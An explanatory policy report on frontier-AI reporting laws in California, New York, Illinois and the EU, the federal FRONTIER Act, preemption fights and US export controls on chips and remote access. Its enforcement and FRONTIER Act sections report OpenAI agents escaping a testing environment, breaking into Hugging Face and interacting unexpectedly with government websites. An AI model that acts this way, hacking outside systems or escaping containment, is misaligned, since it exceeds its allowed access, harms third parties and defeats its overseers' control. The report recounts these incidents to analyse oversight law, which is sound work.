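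Illinois copied most of this and also lets employees report to its emergency agency. But its act omits the rules on proof and legal fees and creates no right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's existing whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, people who work with a provider can report possible violations through a secure tool, and the European Commission has set up a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Commission promises to keep both kinds of report confidential.

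### What nobody checks independently

None of these methods can reliably find a developer that hides its training run. A company could use 1.3×10^26 operations to train a model but record only 9×10^25. According to its own records, it wouldn't be a frontier developer, so it would file nothing in the American states and hire no auditor in Illinois. Officials would have no obvious reason to question it. A whistleblower might tell them, but governments still have no independent technical system for detecting hidden training runs.

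Ansari assessed several ways to build one. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so regulators could start with those records. But the records would not cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer could split a training run between several cloud companies. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

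Electricity use is another clue. If each of Fernhill's 100,000 chips needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (an assumed figure), the run would draw 140 megawatts for 69 days. The power company would notice, but it couldn't tell whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips could measure the operations directly, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chipmakers started now, the counters would not be in wide use until the early 2030s.

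This makes it hard to dismiss the most basic objection to reporting duties, that they can give false reassurance. Legislators who hear that every developer has filed on time may believe the state has the risks under control, when it has only the companies' own accounts of them.

Supporters can point out that filing a report has legal consequences. All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Fernhill reported that experts reviewed one code change in five, and an employee later produced records showing one in fifty, the attorney general would have a strong case. The attorney general would have no case without those records, so giving evaluators more access and employees wider protection would probably do more good than requiring longer reports.

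### What failure costs

| Jurisdiction | Maximum penalty | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York and Illinois, missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | DIGIT or the Illinois agency, after a hearing |

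The EU's percentage determines the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Fernhill has annual revenue of $2 billion, so its maximum fine would be $60 million. In California, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Fernhill earns in less than four and a half hours. A company that expected to lose a month's sales by delaying a model could find it much cheaper to pay the fine.

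Penalties for several violations could add up, but the state laws don't specify how to count violations. If Fernhill sent a summary thirty days late, a court would probably treat that as one violation, though an attorney general might argue for more. The daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement is small as well, at $365,000 for a full year. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A New York spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce this, according to The Paypers.

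In all three states, the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but none of these acts sets a fine for failing to do so. An attorney general might be able to act under a broader law.

In serious cases, the AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Losing customers in 27 countries could cost the provider far more than the fine. This power also lets officials address the danger itself, whereas a fine in California leaves the model in use.

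### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have announced a penalty for a missing or false report, and there seems to be no published study of how fully developers have complied with SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by then. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

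California has gone furthest, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in described in the previous section. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and at the end of September served OpenAI with a subpoena asking for information about the break-in and other cybersecurity incidents and risks. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena doesn't mean that investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware noted in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

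OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A week earlier, the company disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

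California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from his office, accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claims are for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These types of claim are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on whether anyone died or on that law's definition of a critical safety incident. Florida's attorney general has tried a broader approach, asking a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight.

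For a large developer, the fines in the reporting laws may not be the main legal risk. Investigators can subpoena logs and internal messages that no summary would include, and a court may be able to order a company to change how it operates. But California's investigation began after OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack, and the state might not have found out otherwise.

### Burden and free speech

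Companies that operate in several states have to follow overlapping rules, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls an "emerging patchwork". Fernhill had fifteen entries in its 2027 calendar and will also need an annual audit from 2028. The work takes up time that safety staff might otherwise spend testing models.

The states have reduced the duplication by copying one another's wording, so Fernhill can send nearly the same summary to all three. A federal incident-reporting rule could also save Fernhill work, because California and New York can accept one in place of their own. Illinois can too, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the cost of complying still seems modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

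A court could find the free-speech objection more serious. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from speaking or to make them speak. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the limit on stopping speech. It concludes that this limit probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a rule against publishing AI research would be very hard to defend. A reporting duty doesn't stop anyone from publishing, so a developer would have to argue instead that the state is forcing it to speak.

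That argument worked against California in 2024, when the federal appeals court that covers the state found that two of its reporting laws probably violated the First Amendment. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The one in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. Both laws pushed companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

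The state could reply that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a product, and has little to do with which opinions people may read online. Courts are also more lenient towards laws that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells, a principle from the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A model's release date and supported languages are such facts, but an assessment of whether it could help to cause a catastrophe is partly a judgement, on which experts disagree. Keeping the summaries confidential might not prevent a court from striking down the requirement to produce them, because California had promised to keep the assessments in the *NetChoice* case confidential too. If a court did strike it down, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the law's provisions are severable.

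## Federal reporting in the United States: the quarterly scheme of 2023 to 2025 and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government required reports from AI developers before any state did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training the largest models or intended to. Commerce gave the job to BIS, the agency that runs export controls. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological, such as DNA sequences. California's legislature later adopted the 10^26 threshold in almost the same words.

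### A survey law and a quarterly notice

A president can't make private companies hand over information by executive order alone, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. BIS had long used this power to survey industries that supply the armed forces. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had started using the act to make AI developers report.

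In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the survey quarterly. Companies would have had to tell BIS if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a large computing cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months. A large cluster meant one with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. The link speed matters because chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly. A cluster with a maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at a third of that speed, would take about 35 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the training and cluster thresholds fit together fairly well. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

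After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent the company questions, with 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered:

- the company's current and planned training of large models, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response
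- other matters affecting the model's safety and reliability, or national security

If the rule had been in force and Fernhill had expected in the autumn of 2026 to start training its next model in February 2027, it would have had to include the run in its notice for that quarter. Officials could then have asked, before the weights existed, how Fernhill would protect them. Under California's law, officials would probably learn of the model when Fernhill released it, or from a summary of internal use after the quarter had ended. The federal proposal was better in this respect than any current state law.

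The quarterly scheme was weaker in other respects. BIS planned to collect the results of red-team tests but not to require any tests, so a company could have reported that it had done none. Companies would have had no separate duty to report incidents between quarterly notices, and the public would not have seen their answers.

BIS would not have restricted anything under this rule, since its power to control exports comes from a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Fernhill would not have needed BIS's approval to start its training run, release the model or sell access to it, however worrying its answers to BIS were. A company might still have been uneasy about describing its security to the officials who write export rules, because they could have used the information to decide what to control next.

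### The dispute over the legal basis

Opponents argued that the administration was stretching a law about military production to cover AI safety. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". Surveys under the Defense Production Act are usually one-off studies of what an industry can make and where its supply chains are weak. A permanent duty to report every quarter, including on whether a model might help someone build a weapon, looks much more like regulation. The Supreme Court had also made broad readings of old laws riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

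BIS had a reasonable reply. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the armed forces were going to use these models. To judge whether the industry could supply reliable models, officials needed to know how the models performed in tests and how easily someone could steal them. The rule was also limited to collecting information, so the *West Virginia* doctrine applied less obviously to it than to a rule that closed power stations.

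The argument for a single survey seems strong, but the argument for a permanent quarterly duty seems somewhat weaker. No court decided the question. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it. BIS never issued a final rule, so the quarterly notices never became compulsory.

### The Great American AI Act

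The next serious attempt came from Congress, where Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, moved Trahan to support the draft.

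The 269-page draft covered safety and much else, including school curricula, workforce data and computing resources for researchers. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors therefore split it up and put most of the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party.

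The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing body, and put it in charge of the new rules. The July bill instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The sponsors also left out the draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes this omission as odd because the bill sets up a confidential reporting channel open to any member of the public, yet an employee who reported an incident through it could then lose their job.

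### What developers would file

The bill takes most of its duties from the state laws and differs mainly in when those duties start. The table follows the bill's text as introduced, which LegiScan links to.

| Duty | Who | When it would start |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | No date given, so presumably on enactment |
| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | No date given, so presumably on enactment |
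| Other incident reports, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When the Under Secretary opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days |
| Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Large developers | As above |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | One year after enactment |
| Registration, renewed every year | Large developers | One year after enactment |
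| Independent audit of compliance, every year | Large developers | One year after enactment |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | One year after the first licence goes to a verifier with room for a client |

The federal bill's biggest improvement on the state laws is its definition of a critical safety incident. In California and New York, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The federal bill drops that condition. In the earlier example of stolen weights, California might not have heard from Fernhill for 29 days. Under the bill, Fernhill would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of discovering the theft, even if no one had been hurt.

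OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might also count, as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term. One of the sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, evidently had the break-in in mind. She described a system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment and argued that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By late August, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

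Developers could still redact their published reports, but they would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted versions. A developer supplying a model under secrecy rules, for example to an intelligence agency, could delay publishing its report until it released the model more openly, provided that the Under Secretary received the report on time.

Fines would be far higher than under the state laws, because each day of a violation would count separately. If Fernhill sent a quarterly summary thirty days late, it would risk a fine of up to $30 million, compared with probably $1 million in California. Operating without a current registration would cost $10,000 a day, ten times New York's figure. Small frontier developers could also be fined, whereas the main penalties in the state laws don't apply to them. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident reports and internal-use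 summaries and could sue, though a state's case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation.

The bill's rule against false statements is narrower than its state equivalents. It penalises false statements in transparency reports, registration statements and the reports that very large developers file after a verifier's assessment, but not in the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. Lying in a summary would presumably still be a crime, since a general federal law forbids knowingly making false statements to the government.

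### Licensed verifiers

The annual audit would check whether a large developer had kept the promises in its safety framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also need to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether those promises were good enough.

A verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about any recommendations. The verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have a week to send a supplemental report.

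The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard to determine. Suppose a model is likely to speed up drug research but also has a one in ten thousand chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills hundreds of people. A verifier would have to estimate and compare both effects, and no one knows how to measure either well. Taken literally, the test also permits a more useful model to be more dangerous. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to settle much of this through minimum requirements for assessments and approval of each verifier's methods.

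Bullock argues that where developers choose and pay their auditors, as they will in Illinois, auditors will compete to cause developers the least trouble. Licensing is meant to prevent this. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to provide for revoking a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

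Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed verifier would be immune from nearly all claims arising from a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take on work where a single mistake could bankrupt them, but this is a lot of protection for people whose job is to be careful.

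It is also unclear what would happen if a verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate and the developer disagreed. Bullock raised this about the June draft, under which a company could hire an auditor, let the auditor see its files and then do nothing meaningful about the recommendations. The July bill still requires the developer only to describe its response to the recommendations, not to follow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made the related complaint that the developer would still decide whether to release a seriously threatening model.

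### Emergency orders

In the most serious cases, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral from a verifier. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

Suppose the Secretary served Fernhill with a provisional order on 1 March 2027. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and Fernhill would normally have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order could last at most 45 days, until 15 April. Fernhill would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. If Fernhill asked on the last day, the Secretary could take until 10 April to decide, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional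 one lapsed.

A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so one issued on 12 April would run until 11 July. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Fernhill could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but until one was issued, it could challenge the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for more than a month before a judge considered the evidence.

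Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so Fernhill couldn't avoid it by distilling the model into a new one with a different name.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition would let a Secretary act because such a risk exists today, even if the disaster were years away. The word "imminent" suggests that the sponsors meant something much narrower, and a court might well read it that way.

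These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This part of the bill bears most directly on export controls. If BIS used export law to take a model offline for that reason, its action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. BIS could still act on other grounds, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army, so there would probably be disputes over its real reason.

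Bullock argues for federal legislation partly because in June the government used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's models, relying on powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give reasons, meet deadlines and notify Congress within three days. Developers could proceed until the government ordered them to stop, so the power would be quite different from a licensing system.

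### The fight over state laws

The bill's most disputed provision would preempt, or override, state laws. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject or void their existing rules.

Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws were much broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC seems right, because the order can't strike down a state law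 itself, though the task force can ask a judge to.

The administration has also lobbied the states directly. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

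Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA and supports one national standard, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and leave companies unsure which rules applied. He argued that inconsistent requirements cost small businesses the most and might drive some services out of certain states. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

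That estimate is a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act. It covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 passed in 2025 alone, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The three state laws on frontier safety already have similar requirements, and they affect only a few developers, not small businesses, which don't train models with 10^26 operations.

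A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government could regulate AI more effectively than the states. Bullock thinks serious regulation may become necessary within a few years, that only the federal government has the expertise and resources for it, and that it can't build them up in a few months. Federal officials could also write detailed standards. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily. California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

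### Bullock's argument about the earlier draft

Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption clause. For three years, the clause would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock expects them to consider what a state law does as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals treated in certain ways, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law prevented the state from doing. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots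 could be void if the only realistic way to comply was to train the model differently.

On that reading, the draft would have removed much more than the frontier safety laws. Bullock lists a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on disclosing training data, and Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic bias. The draft might also have removed some state laws protecting children from chatbots. Bullock thinks an even greater loss would have been the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable and the risks harder to deny. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also warned that technology companies would use the clause to attack state measures in court.

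By contrast, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented the draft as a way to turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into nationwide standards. Bullock would accept a one-for-one exchange, in which states gave up rules on frontier transparency, audits and incidents and got strong federal rules on the same subjects, but the draft removed far more state rules than it replaced.

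### Preemption in the July bill

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that exchange. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchases. California's public-nuisance suit against OpenAI could presumably continue.

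The word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that the bill blocks only later duties, not those already in force. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but the argument is good enough that someone would probably make it in court.

A more serious problem is that the bill gives no start date for preemption, so it would take effect immediately, while most of the federal duties would start later. If the president had signed the bill on 1 December 2026, California would have had to stop enforcing its requirements for incident reports and quarterly summaries that day, but the Under Secretary would have had until 30 May 2027 to open a channel for the federal ones. For up to six months, there might have been no frontier-safety law in the country requiring a developer to tell anyone that its weights had been stolen, except in an emergency. The duty to publish a safety framework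 would have lapsed for a year.

ARI objected to the same gap, noting that the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop, and criticised the lack of an expiry date. The July bill's freeze is permanent, though narrower than the June draft's, which would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill is therefore harsher on the frontier safety laws themselves. Congress could fix the gap fairly easily by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

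### The rewrite and the bill's prospects

By December the sponsors no longer agreed on the preemption clause. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She said in her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow, but it had not appeared by the end of November.

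A floor would answer most of the states' objections but give companies much less of what they wanted. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would probably give way to a 72-hour federal one. New York could argue that its demand for frameworks "in detail" is more protective than the federal rule, while a developer could argue that it is only different. Courts would have to decide law by law, and until they did, Fernhill's lawyers would probably tell it to comply with both the state and federal rules.

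The bill has made very little progress. LegiScan records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House floor vote in December, but by 6 December there was no sign of a vote. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new version introduced in January would face a Congress less willing to override the states.

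The FRONTIER Act would also compete with other bills. Ted Lieu, the fourth-ranking House Democrat, opposes any federal limit on how strict state rules can be and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders.

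None of the three speakers on the 1 December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers thought some narrower federal legislation was likely. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate in November, plans to reintroduce his reporting bill there in the coming session.

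## How export controls reach chips, model weights and access to models

Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier developers, but it has long let the executive branch restrict exports. The main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules work best for chips, because chips have to be physically shipped. They fit model weights less easily, and it is doubtful whether they cover the use of a model over the internet.

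### When an export needs a licence

An exporter first works out whether the EAR apply to what it wants to send. The EAR cover goods, software and technology (roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use something). They apply to nearly everything in the United States and to American products anywhere in the world. They also apply to some foreign products, such as those containing enough controlled American parts or made with certain American technology. BIS can therefore control an Nvidia chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships straight to Malaysia.

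The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Computers that contain these chips come under 4A090. Most ordinary products aren't on the list, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

The export rules for a listed item depend largely on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and its strictest chip rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, which consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

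Export controls also depend on the recipient and the purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence, and it restricts exports for uses such as missiles, chemical weapons and military intelligence, even if the item isn't on the control list. Exporters can't avoid these restrictions by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that something is true.

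Suppose Fernhill wants to send a server full of advanced chips abroad. It can send the server to its own office in Paris without a licence, but it needs one to send it to Vietnam because of the destination. It also needs one to sell the server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris, because the chip rules also depend on where the parent company has its headquarters. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026.

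To get a licence, the exporter tells BIS who the parties are, what item it wants to send, how many, and what the buyer will do with them. The Defense, State and Energy departments can also review the application. BIS can grant the licence, grant it with conditions, refuse it, or return the application without a decision, for example because the exporter left something out or doesn't need a licence. The regulations allow 90 days for most applications, but that period can be paused while officials wait for information, and the exporter can't ship in the meantime.

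BIS often announces in advance how it will treat a type of application. Under a presumption of approval, it will normally grant the licence, and under a presumption of denial, it will normally refuse. It can also say that it will consider each case on its merits. For some exports, a "licence exception" lets a company that meets certain conditions skip the application. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

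### Deemed exports, private letters and published information

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the EAR treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, when an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled chip designs at Fernhill's office in California, Fernhill is exporting the designs to India. It needs a licence if sending them there would need one. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

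The definition of a release has limits. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS explained in 2016 that someone who only sees an item briefly, or who could access the technology but hasn't, has not necessarily received the technology.

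BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issues a public rule. A letter is much quicker to issue than a rule, which helps if a shipment is about to leave. But the government doesn't publish the letters, so competitors may go on making the same sales without knowing that officials object.

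The EAR don't cover information or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer that puts its model weights online for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the regulations. This means a company could need a licence to send its weights to one customer but not to publish them for everyone. Harvard Law Review links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

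### The controls on chips

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

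The current controls date from October 2022. A year later BIS added a test of performance density, which accounts for a chip's size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), by the autumn of 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

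In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H200 can qualify. However, the exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

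Congress may soon tighten the controls. By 3 December, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but neither chamber had passed the final package. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

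### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them in a foreign data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because companies there were building data centres to serve Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule already applies, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

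An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. That threshold equals the computing power of 758 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed of Fernhill's chips, so the rule restricts far more than frontier training runs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low.

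A low threshold makes it harder for a customer to split its order among operators to stay under it. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips and every operator would be below the limit. With a limit ten times higher, it could get about 70,000 the same way. BIS already adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so one operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several sites.

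The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre's Chinese business later grows past the threshold, the operator needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within the country. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

The rule has two sizeable gaps. A supplier that reports the arrangement doesn't need a licence if the data centre provides the computing power only for recommending products or content to users, as online shops and social media companies do. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, but not in Japan.

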